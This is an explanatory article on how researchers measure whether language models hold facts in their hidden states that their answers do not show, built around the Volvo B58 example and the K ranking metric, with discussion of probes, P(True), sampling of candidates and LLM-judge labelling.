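# Measuring whether language models know more facts internally than they state: closed-book entity and trivia questions

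## What is being compared, and why the two sides might differ

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training it stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Since about 2022 researchers have asked whether such models also hold facts that do not reach their written answers, and how many. One test collects many candidate answers to a factual question and scores each one in two ways. An external score uses only the probabilities the model outputs. An internal score uses hidden states, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce those probabilities. If the internal score ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any external score does, researchers call this hidden knowledge. The term does not imply that the model is concealing anything on purpose.

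For example, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model's most probable answer is "BMW", which is wrong. Researchers can also measure the probability the model assigns to any other answer, and they can record the hidden states it computes when it reads the question followed by a candidate answer. A small trained classifier, called a probe, can compute a score for that candidate from the hidden states.

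| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

BMW leads by a wide margin when the answers are ranked by probability, and "Volvo Buses" is far behind. The probe ranks the two correct answers highest, with "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, although "Volvo" only narrowly beats "BMW Group". "Volvo Buses" is the answer recorded in the dataset, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This case is hand-picked, but it fits the overall result, an average relative gap of 40% between internal and external knowledge across three models.

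Questions like this one are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from its parameters, without documents or search. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* by Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who compared the setting to an exam for which a student must memorise everything beforehand. They trained Google's T5 models further on questions and answers, and found that larger models scored higher. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz-league questions, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. If the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, the score reflects reading as well as recall. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that adding such a passage sharply raises accuracy at every size of the small nanochat models it examines.

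### Why one answer is a poor measure

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The answer likelihood P(a|q) is the probability of a whole answer a to a question q. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, which produces the greedy answer. Sampling draws each next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated attempts can give different answers.

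Greedy decoding can miss the likeliest answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked which city the Empire State Building is in. Its first token is "New" with probability 0.40, "Boston" with 0.35 and "NYC" with 0.25. After "New" comes "York" with 0.55 or "Orleans" with 0.45. Greedy decoding produces "New York", which has a probability of 0.22, while the likeliest single answer is "Boston", at 0.35. The right city has a total probability of 0.47, split between "New York" and "NYC". The greedy answer is right in this case and the likeliest answer is wrong, but neither shows how the probability is spread.

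With short answers, the first of these problems is small in practice. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most likely answer from 1,000 samples raised that only to 22.3%, so most of the errors must have another cause.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives three reasons why a model may produce a false statement that it could recognise as false. First, an early token can commit the model to a sentence that is hard to finish truthfully. For example, "Pluto is the" can easily continue with "smallest", since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, and GPT-4 completed the sentence with the false claim that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system. Second, correct answers may have many wordings that split the probability, so a single wrong wording can be more likely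 than any of them. Third, sampling sometimes draws an unlikely token.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much a model's answer depends on the first token, by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy. The correct token gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error does not by itself show that the model had stored the fact. A control experiment provides stronger evidence. When the correct start was outside a model's own top candidates, the model still continued it more confidently than a wrong start with the same answer type and prior probability.

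Differences in wording can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. "NYC" and "New York City" are both right, but exact-match marking accepts only the strings on its list. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that the automatic procedure had marked wrong. Twenty differed from the listed answer only in phrasing, such as an actress's full name in place of her stage name. Another twenty were correct but missing from the list, and seventeen were for questions that can't be answered without knowing when they were asked. The remaining 62% were plain errors. The phrasing of the question matters too, since a model can answer one version correctly and fail on a paraphrase. For these reasons, Gekhman and colleagues look at the scores of many candidate answers rather than just the one that decoding produces.

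### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each token, a vector of numbers that feeds into the next layer. Meta's Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. The model computes next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so any information in its outputs was in the hidden states first. The hidden states may also contain information that the outputs don't reveal, because the outputs reflect which continuation is likely, and a likely continuation can be false.

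Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's hidden states may carry information about whether a statement is true because this helps predict the text that follows. TheSentence "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to be followed by an explanation that this is an old misconception, while the correct version is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets. They also expected the last layer to concentrate on the next token, which would make information about truth easier to find in earlier layers. Their results with Llama 2 7B fit this expectation. A classifier using the middle layer labelled 83% of statements correctly, compared with 71% for one using the last layer.

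A linear probe is about the simplest instrument for the purpose. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

score = σ(θ·h + b)

To find the weights θ, a researcher feeds the model questions with answers labelled right or wrong and records the hidden state at the end of each question-answer pair. An optimiser then adjusts θ and b, but not the language model, until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The probe learns a single direction in the space of hidden states, and the researcher then tests whether this direction also separates right from wrong answers to questions outside the training set.

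The direction a probe finds doesn't necessarily represent truth, because a probe picks up whatever separates the labels. *GRADE* (2026) points out that hidden states also carry much other information, including the length and style of the input. If the right answers in a training set tend to be shorter, the probe may learn length instead. Part of any gap between the probe and the model's outputs may also come from the hundreds or thousands of labelled examples that only the probe was given.

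### Work before 2024

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models judge their own answers. They sampled an answer to a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", then showed the model the question and its answer and had it choose between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability the model gave to "True". These values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. They improved when examples were added, and improved further with model size, up to the largest model of 52 billion parameters. Showing the model several of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped on short answers.

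P(True) is still an external score, because it uses only output probabilities. But it can differ greatly from the probability of generating the same answer. On the Volvo question, Gemma's P(True) for "Volvo Buses" was 0.980, though it practically never generates that answer. Its P(True) for "BMW Group" was also 0.980, so the score did not distinguish between the two answers.

Later in 2022 came an attempt to bypass the outputs altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried that training can reward text that people imitate or approve of whether or not it is true. Their method fits a linear probe without any labels. It writes out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, and reads the hidden states of both versions. After subtracting the average hidden state of all the "yes" versions and of all the "no"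 versions, so that the bare word does not give the game away, it fits the probe to make this quantity small:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "yes" and "no" versions are true. The first term is smallest when the two add up to one. The second penalizes the trivial solution of setting both to 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this probe reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The method doesn't identify which of its two groups is the "yes" group, and the evaluation used whichever assignment scored higher, which could only raise the probe's accuracy. A prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9% without lowering the probe's accuracy. Most of the other models were robust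 to the prompt. The datasets were largely about things like the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news story, so these results are only weak evidence about the recall of facts.

Azaria and Mitchell came closer to that. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and companies. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT for a verdict, with a few examples, gave about 54%, close to chance. That is a weak baseline, and some of the difference may only reflect how badly OPT responded to such prompts. Their point that raw probability is a poor guide to truth is more convincing. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" roughly 18,000 times the probability of "The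 world is round and rotates", since the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are.

Two later papers question what classifiers of this kind detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and others on altered versions of the statements, and attributes much of the apparent ability to tell true statements from false ones to superficial resemblance.

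By the end of 2023, researchers also knew that probes and prompts sometimes disagree about the same statement, as Gekhman and colleagues note in their review of this work. Probes tended to be slightly more reliable. The disagreements occurred mostly where either the probe or the output was uncertain, so they are poor evidence that a model is lying, although some researchers had compared them to deception.

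### From single statements to rankings

All these studies evaluated one statement or yes-no question at a time. None ranked many answers to the same question, which makes it hard to say that a model knows a particular fact. For example, a model could recognise that Stellantis does not make the Volvo B58 without knowing which company does.

A classifier can also do well on a mixed set of statements by detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) shows how well this can work. Classifiers trained on a different model's hidden states predicted a model's correctness about as well as classifiers trained on that model's own. On factual questions, the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, but only when the test was limited to cases where the models disagreed. Ranking the answers to a single question removes this shortcut, because the question's difficulty is the same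 for every answer.

In the Volvo table, the probe ranks both correct answers above the four incorrect ones, but its highest score is only 0.465. A classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject all six candidates. Its accuracy would be four out of six, the same as if it rejected every answer regardless of score. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) introduced comparisons within one question, using a probe to choose among sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues then defined knowledge as the share of correctly ranked pairs.

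### Who would use the estimate

Developers would use this comparison to decide what to fix. If a model gets a fact wrong because the fact was never stored in its parameters, it needs more or better training data. If the fact is stored but the model doesn't state it, it is more useful to improve how the model generates and selects answers, for instance by sampling many candidates and using an internal score to pick one. Azaria and Mitchell had a more modest application in mind, a classifier that runs alongside the model and marks doubtful statements before the user reads them.

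The other users are people who evaluate what a model could reveal. Gekhman and colleagues warn that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly, including sensitive information that nobody meant to share. An evaluator who prompts a model a thousand times and never sees a certain answer might reasonably conclude that the model doesn't know it. On the Volvo question that conclusion would have been doubtful, since the probe ranked the missing answer first. Overestimating hidden knowledge is also harmful, because developers then look for facts the model never stored, and evaluators raise alarms over a probe that has only learned to recognise what a right answer looks like.

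## Turning the comparison into a number

Gekhman and colleagues start from a fact in the form of subject, relation and object, such as France, capital, Paris. The subject and relation give the question, and the object is the answer. Their definition of knowledge uses three sets:

- Q contains every phrasing of the question, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?"
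- Ã contains every plausible answer, meaning every name for every entity of the same type as the object. For this question it includes "Paris", "London" and "The city of New York".
- A is the correct part of Ã. It contains every name for the object itself, such as "Paris" and "The city of Paris".

A scoring function S takes a question q and a candidate answer and returns a number, which should be higher for correct answers. To compute K, a researcher pairs every correct answer a with every incorrect answer b and counts the pairs in which a scores higher:

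K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of correct answers × number of incorrect answers)

K for a fact is the mean of this value over all the phrasings in Q, but the study used only one phrasing per fact because scoring more would have taken too much computation. K* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so its average over a dataset is the share of facts with a perfect ranking.

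Under this definition, a model has a separate amount of knowledge, K, for each scoring function, such as answer likelihood or a probe. Every K is computed from the same questions, candidates and labels, so researchers can compare the values directly. If a scoring function has trained parameters, as a probe does, its training data must not include the fact being tested.

The formula covers only plausible answers, so a score could in principle rank a string like "#%" above "Paris" without lowering K. An extended version of the definition sets K to zero whenever an implausible string outscores a plausible answer. Gekhman and colleagues expect any reasonable score to pass this check and leave it out of the main formula. Answer likelihood would probably do poorly on this check, since many acceptable but unusual wordings have almost no probability.

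The condition for hidden knowledge is then an inequality between averages over the whole dataset:

mean K(internal score) > highest mean K of any external score + Δ

The definition averages each external score's results over the full dataset before taking the maximum, so a researcher can't pick a different best score for each question. The margin Δ rules out trivial differences. In the study, the margin came from a significance test. The researchers split the test questions into 50 groups, computed K in each group, and required a paired t-test to give p < 0.05. This guards against a lucky sample of questions, but not against the possibility that nobody tried a good external score.

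### Eight pairs for one bus

The Volvo B58 question has two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The table ranks the candidates by each score, with the correct ones in bold. One of the scores is length-normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which reduces the penalty on long answers.

| Score | Candidates from highest to lowest | Pairs won by "Volvo" | Pairs won by "Volvo Buses" | K |
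|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(a\|q) | BMW 0.761, **Volvo** 0.012, BMW Group 0.001, then Stellantis, BMW engines and **Volvo Buses**, all about 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Length-normalised P(a\|q) | BMW 0.873, BMW Group 0.114, **Volvo** 0.110, Stellantis 0.041, BMW engines 0.036, **Volvo Buses** 0.001 | 2 | 0 | 2/8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group 0.980 and **Volvo Buses** 0.980, BMW 0.941, **Volvo** 0.926, BMW engines 0.245, Stellantis about 0 | 2 | 3 | 5/8 |
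| Probe | **Volvo Buses** 0.465, **Volvo** 0.080, BMW Group 0.065, BMW engines 0.028, BMW 0.024, Stellantis 0.002 | 4 | 4 | 8/8 |

Under answer likelihood, "Volvo" loses only to "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" comes last and loses all four of its pairs. Normalising for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so "Volvo" loses one more pair. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" much higher, above "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". Of the four methods, only the probe gets every pair right, so only the probe has K* = 1.

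The inequality in the formula is strict, so the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" under P(True) counts as a failure. Many other measures give half credit for a tie, which would make K 5.5/8 here. The choice matters more for coarser scores. If a researcher replaced P(True) with a plain verdict, "correct" above 0.5 and "incorrect" below, four candidates would tie at "correct". K would then be 4/8 under the strict rule and 6/8 with half credit.

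Random scores without ties would win half the pairs on average, so both likelihood scores do worse than chance on this question. Reversing the length-normalised ranking would win six of the eight pairs, more than P(True) does, though it isn't a sensible general method. A single question therefore can't establish hidden knowledge. With so few pairs, some simple rule based on the outputs will often do well by luck, and only averaging over many questions can show that it was luck.

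K also depends on which candidates are in the list. Gekhman and colleagues point out that with only "Volvo" and "BMW engines" to compare, all the methods would give a similar ranking. Each of the four scores would then have K = 1, and the gap would vanish. If only "Volvo Buses", which the model never produced, were removed instead, answer likelihood would rank three of the remaining four pairs correctly, P(True) two and the probe all four. Answer likelihood would become the best external score, and the gap would shrink from 37.5 points to 25.

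### Why the comparison stays within one question

Most studies of probes report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. For the candidates of a single question, AUROC equals K if there are no ties. However, studies usually pool the answers to all questions before computing AUROC. If 500 questions all have the same number of correct candidates and the same number of incorrect ones, only one in 500 of the pooled correct-incorrect pairs compares answers to the same question.

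*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how pooling responses across questions can mislead. One question has nine correct responses out of ten, and all ten get a score of 1. Another has one correct response out of ten, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because all responses to the same question have the same score. Under the strict rule of Gekhman and colleagues, K would be 0 for both questions.

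A score like this is easy to obtain from a real model. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on hidden states recorded after the model had read a question but before it generated any of the answer. On models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly, including on knowledge datasets they had not seen in training. Such a probe can't distinguish "Volvo" from "BMW", because it produces its score before the model has answered. It could still have a high AUROC over a dataset that mixes easy and hard questions.

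The evidence suggests that scores can behave very differently in the two settings, so this can matter in practice. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obtaining a model's confidence in its answer, using nine models and four reasoning datasets. Having the model write 0 or 1 as its confidence gave the lowest calibration error, 0.005, which means that after rescaling, the stated confidence closely matched how often the answers were right. But this method properly ranked only 52.2% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. P(True) had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but properly ranked 62.3% of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with measures based on next-token probabilities. For all five of their reasoning models, these measures better predicted which questions a model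 tends to get right than which response to a question is right. Both studies mostly used mathematics and science problems, so the size of the difference may not be the same for factual recall.

Taubenfeld and colleagues' measure resembles K but pools the within-question pairs from the whole dataset, so questions with more pairs count for more. With 30 sampled answers, a question with 15 correct answers contributes 225 pairs, while a question with one correct answer contributes 29. K weights both questions equally, which suits a study of factual knowledge because each question stands for one fact.

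### Rejecting wrong answers is easier than knowing the right one

Comparing answers to the same question removes the shortcut through question difficulty, but a score can still reach a fairly high K by ruling out a few bad answers. On the Volvo question, P(True) orders five of the eight pairs correctly, and four of those five involve "BMW engines" or "Stellantis", the two candidates it clearly rejects. The other four candidates all score above 0.92, and P(True) orders only one pair among them correctly. The K of 5/8 therefore mostly reflects that the model can tell two bad answers from the rest, which is weak evidence that it knows who makes the bus.

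Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking all the candidates is much more likely to reflect knowledge than classifying single statements. That is true if the incorrect candidates are hard to rule out, but otherwise K mostly measures how well the model eliminates obviously wrong answers. K* is more demanding because the correct answers must also rank above the most tempting wrong one.

Neither measure directly shows whether the top-ranked answer is right. An example from Gekhman and colleagues has two correct wordings, c1 and c2, and three wrong answers, w1 to w3. One model ranks them c1, w1, w2, w3, c2, and another ranks them w1, c1, c2, w2, w3. If each model gave its top-ranked answer, only the first would be correct. But K is 3/6 for the first and 4/6 for the second, because the second ranks both correct wordings fairly high. (The paper divides by ten, but its definition gives six pairs.)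 K* is 0 for both. Gekhman and colleagues defend counting every correct wording because a model that checks other people's answers must recognise them all.

They also offer a formula for how K affects the chance of picking a right answer from a batch of samples. With one correct answer and m incorrect ones, the chance is K to the power m. At K = 0.9 and m = 10 this gives 0.35, so even a high K may not be enough to rank the right answer first. The formula gets the direction of K's effect right but overstates the difficulty, because it treats the m comparisons as independent when they all involve the same correct answer. At K = 0.5 and m = 10, for example, it gives about one chance in a thousand, while a random ordering of the eleven candidates puts the right one first one time in eleven.

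Because K* is strict, it is sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose the judge had mistakenly marked "BMW" as a correct answer to the Volvo question. The probe scores "BMW" below "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", so its K would fall from 8/8 to 7/9, but its K* would fall from 1 to 0. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues use K as their main measure.

### Points and percentages

A gap in K can appear as a difference in points or as a percentage of the external value. The numbers in this table are invented.

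| Model | Best external K | Internal K | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 12.5% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 | 20% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 10 | 50% |

For each model, the internal score orders ten more pairs per hundred correctly than the external score does, yet the relative gap is four times as large for model C as for model A. This is because the relative gap is the difference divided by the external value, so it grows as that value shrinks. K can't exceed 1, which limits the relative gap to 25% for model A and 400% for model C. Model C has the largest relative gap in the table, although both of its scores order pairs less accurately than chance.

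The average relative gap also depends on whether a researcher averages the gaps or the K values. The mean of the three relative gaps is 27.5%. Averaging the K values first gives an external mean of 0.50 and an internal mean of 0.60, for a relative gap of 20%. The 40% that Gekhman and colleagues report is a mean of relative gaps across models, so it can't be converted to points without the underlying external values.

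The choice of unit can change which model shows the larger gap. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the accuracy of greedy decoding with that of answers a probe chose from 1,000 samples. Using the probe raised accuracy from 22.1% to 25.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 18.8% to 22.0% for Mistral 7B. Llama gained slightly more in points (3.3 against 3.2), but Mistral gained more in relative terms (17.0% against 14.9%). Points are easier to compare across models, and a relative gap means little unless the external value is reported with it.

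### A difference between two underestimates

The definition compares an internal score with the best of all external scores, which include every prompt that asks the model to check an answer and every way of combining the resulting probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested only the three external scores in the Volvo table. If a better one exists, the true external value is higher than they measured, and the gap is smaller.

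Omitting an output score can reverse the conclusion. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks. Their internal score used the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. It beat cloze scoring, which rates an answer by the probability of its text, in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, so a researcher who had tried only cloze scoring would have reported an internal advantage almost everywhere. But the best output score based on lettered options beat the internal score in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

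The loss can also come from discarding part of the output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Even so, the difference between its raw output scores for "yes" and "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and this difference alone reached an AUROC of 0.887. A probe reached 0.964, an advantage of only 0.076. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports the same effect on mathematics problems, where comparing a probe with the model's yes-or-no verdict instead of its probability of "yes" would have increased the probe's apparent advantage by up to 0.29 AUROC.

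The measured gap could also be too small, because Gekhman and colleagues tested only one kind of internal score, a linear probe on the hidden state at a single layer. A better method might extract more from the same hidden states. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) similarly treats a probe's performance on held-out data as a lower bound on the information that hidden states carry about a property.

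Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) made this argument earlier about external measurements, in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They noted that a model may fail to complete "Obama is a ... by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a ...". Any one prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. By searching for better prompts, they raised accuracy on a set of fill-in-the-blank facts from 31.1% to 39.6% without changing the models' knowledge.

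A measured gap is thus the difference between two values that are both likely to be too low. Leaving sampling error aside:

measured gap = true gap + external shortfall − internal shortfall

A shortfall is the distance between the best score a study obtains and the best score possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible internal K is 0.70 and the best possible external K is 0.60, so the true gap is 10 points. A study with a good probe and poor prompts might measure 0.65 internally and 0.50 externally, and report a gap of 15 points. Another with a weaker probe and better prompts might measure 0.62 and 0.58, and report a gap of 4 points.

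Gekhman and colleagues write that their results "should be interpreted as a lower bound", because they tried only one internal function. Their probe result is a lower bound on what an internal score could achieve, but the gap between internal and external scores would be a lower bound only if they had also found the best external score. Without that, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. One successful internal score is enough to support the claim that hidden knowledge exists, so a mediocre probe can only make that claim harder to prove. But an external score that they did not test could overturn it.

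## Choosing questions, collecting candidate answers and labelling them

K is only as informative as the questions, candidate answers and labels used to compute it. If the questions are easy to guess, a score can rank the answers well even if the model hasn't stored the facts. Faulty labels can create a false gap between two scores or hide a real one.

### Four relations out of 24

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced this dataset to test search systems. It covers 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with one question template for each, such as "Where was [X] born?" Every fact comes with a supporting Wikipedia sentence, so it probably appears at least once in the training data of a model trained on Wikipedia.

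Gekhman and colleagues wanted relations whose answers are hard to guess and clearly either correct or incorrect. Only five of the 24 relations met both conditions: spouse, manufacturer, record label, author and child. They dropped child to save computation, because it often depends on much the same knowledge as spouse.

Seven relations, including profession and capital city, were too easy to guess. There are only about 200 capitals, and some professions are much more common than others. A score that always ranked "politician" above "beekeeper" would often be right without using any information about the person. The other twelve relations allow more than one kind of answer. If Wikidata gives someone's birthplace as Boston and the model answers "Massachusetts", the answer could reasonably be labelled correct or incorrect. The owner of something may also be a person or a company.

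A question can be ambiguous even when its relation is clear. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), which extends EntityQuestions with answers at several levels of detail, found several possible Wikidata entries for about 30% of the names it looked up. For example, two books can share a title, and if the model names the author of the other book, its answer counts as wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues then removed duplicates, questions with more than one recorded answer, and questions that contain the answer. The Volvo B58 question passes this last filter because the recorded answer is "Volvo Buses" and the question contains only "Volvo". They drew 500 questions per relation from what remained. They later dropped every question with a labelling error on any candidate, and set aside a tenth of the rest for development. This left 1,770 test questions for Llama 3 8B, 1,683 for Mistral 7B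 and 1,735 for Gemma 2 9B. Removing only the faulty candidates would have kept some questions but made their lists of candidate answers less complete.

The probe's training questions came from a separate part of EntityQuestions. Questions about marriage needed an extra filter, because "Who is A married to?" and "Who is B married to?" test the same fact if A and B are married to each other. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

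### Wrong answers from the model itself

In principle, the candidates for a spouse question include all 8.2 billion people alive, which is too many to score. A random sample of them would be nearly useless because almost every name would be obviously wrong. K would then be close to 1 for any reasonable score, and no gap could appear.

Gekhman and colleagues instead got the wrong answers from the model they were testing. They prompted it to reply with only the entity, recorded the greedy answer, and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, so a likely mistake such as "BMW" easily gets onto the list of candidates. Many samples are repeats, and the study's counts for the spouse relation imply a little over 200 distinct candidates per question.

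The prompts gave Llama and Mistral, but not Gemma, the option of answering "None". Since "None" would count as an incorrect candidate, the candidate lists may differ slightly between models for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues checked whether 1,000 samples were enough by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers as the sample grew. Mistral's total levelled off. On author questions, the last 200 samples added only 0.003, so they were repeats or very improbable answers. The sample therefore covers most of what the model is likely to produce, but it can still miss the right answer. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, and one with a probability of 0.00001 has a 99% chance.

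The gold answer, the one recorded in the dataset, was missing from the samples for 64% of questions on average. For 56% of questions, the samples contained no correct answer. For the rest of the 64%, the model had produced only some other correct wording, as it did with "Volvo".

If none of a question's candidate answers is correct, there are no pairs to compare and K is undefined. Dropping those questions would leave only facts that the model can already produce, and exclude the cases where hidden knowledge could be most striking. Setting K to 0 would assume that the model doesn't know the fact, which is what the study is meant to test. Gekhman and colleagues therefore added the gold answer by hand whenever it was missing. This raises K for answer likelihood, and raises it much more for the probe.

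This puts answer likelihood at a disadvantage. Sampling tends to produce wrong answers that the model gives a relatively high probability, while a gold answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a low one. The same gold answer might score higher than random names. P(True) and the probe don't have this built-in disadvantage, so P(True) is the fairer external score to compare with the probe on these questions.

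At the other extreme, every sampled answer was correct for about 8% of questions. These also have no pairs, and Gekhman and colleagues discarded them, though they note that they could have set K to 1 instead. The choice has a small effect on the gap. For example, using invented numbers, if the external K were 0.50 and the internal K 0.60 on the other 92%, including the easy questions at K = 1 would raise these to 0.54 and 0.632 and reduce the relative gap from 20% to 17%. The counts of test questions given above probably still include these cases, because only 2% to 6% of the original 2,000 questions are missing from the test and development sets combined. If so, the averages are based on closer to 1,600 questions per model.

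### Labelling the candidates

With hundreds of thousands of candidates, labelling has to be automatic. The simplest method, exact match, never accepts a wrong answer but rejects many correct ones that differ in wording.

Labels based on word overlap can distort comparisons between scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated methods for detecting false answers after replacing ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, with a second language model that labels the answers (an LLM judge). The AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on output probabilities, fell by as much as 45.9%. Villuri and colleagues found that keyword-based labels can also create a false probe signal.

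Gekhman and colleagues used an LLM judge, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, for every candidate that failed exact match. They chose it because it is larger than the three models under test and comes from a different family. It receives the question, the gold answer and the candidate. Simply asking for a verdict didn't work well enough, and neither did ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so they wrote a small decision procedure for each relation. For spouses it goes as follows:

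1. If the gold answer is not a person, output "wrong gold".
2. If the candidate is not a person, output "incorrect".
3. If both refer to exactly the same person, output "correct".
4. Otherwise, check again that they are two different people. Output "incorrect" if they are and "error" if not.

Sometimes the judge followed the steps but gave the wrong final letter. Simple text checks can catch this, for instance by looking for the word "different" in the judge's fourth step when the answer was labelled correct.

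Giving the judge the gold answer makes its task much easier, because it only has to compare two names. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on mathematics problems using Scott's π, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference.

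To check their judge, Gekhman and colleagues labelled 1,080 candidates by hand. Incorrect answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 16 correct answers. They instead took 540 candidates that the judge had accepted and 540 that it had rejected, spread evenly over the models and relations, and re-weighted the results to match the real proportions.

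For the spouse relation, the three models together produced 669 exact matches, 2,887 other answers that the judge accepted and 311,324 that it rejected. The researchers checked 135 of the accepted answers and found 129 correct, or 95.5%. At that rate, about 2,757 of the 2,887 were correct and 130 were wrong. Adding the exact matches gives about 3,426 correct answers out of 3,556, a precision of about 96%. Exact match alone would have found 669 of the 3,426, a recall of just under 20%.

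| Relation | Judge's precision | Exact match's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.4% | 19.5% |
| Author | 94.0% | 35.0% |
| Manufacturer | 90.8% | 18.6% |
| Record label | 100% | 39.6% |

The judge was also more than 99% accurate in every relation, but accuracy means little here because nearly all candidates are wrong. Even exact match, which misses most of the correct answers, is 98% to 99% accurate. The judge's precision was lowest for manufacturers, where about one accepted answer in eleven was wrong. Company names may be harder to compare than people's names, since a parent company and its subsidiary often share a name.

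The judge's estimated recall is 100%, because none of the rejected answers in the sample turned out to be correct. Gekhman and colleagues say the true value is probably slightly lower, but their sample is too small to rule out a much lower one. Finding no errors in 135 spouse cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 2.2%. Among 311,324 rejected answers, that rate would mean about 6,800 missed correct answers and a recall of only a third. Pooling all 540 rejected cases raises this worst-case recall to about two thirds. The true recall is probably far better, since most rejected answers plainly name someone else, but showing this would require a much larger sample.

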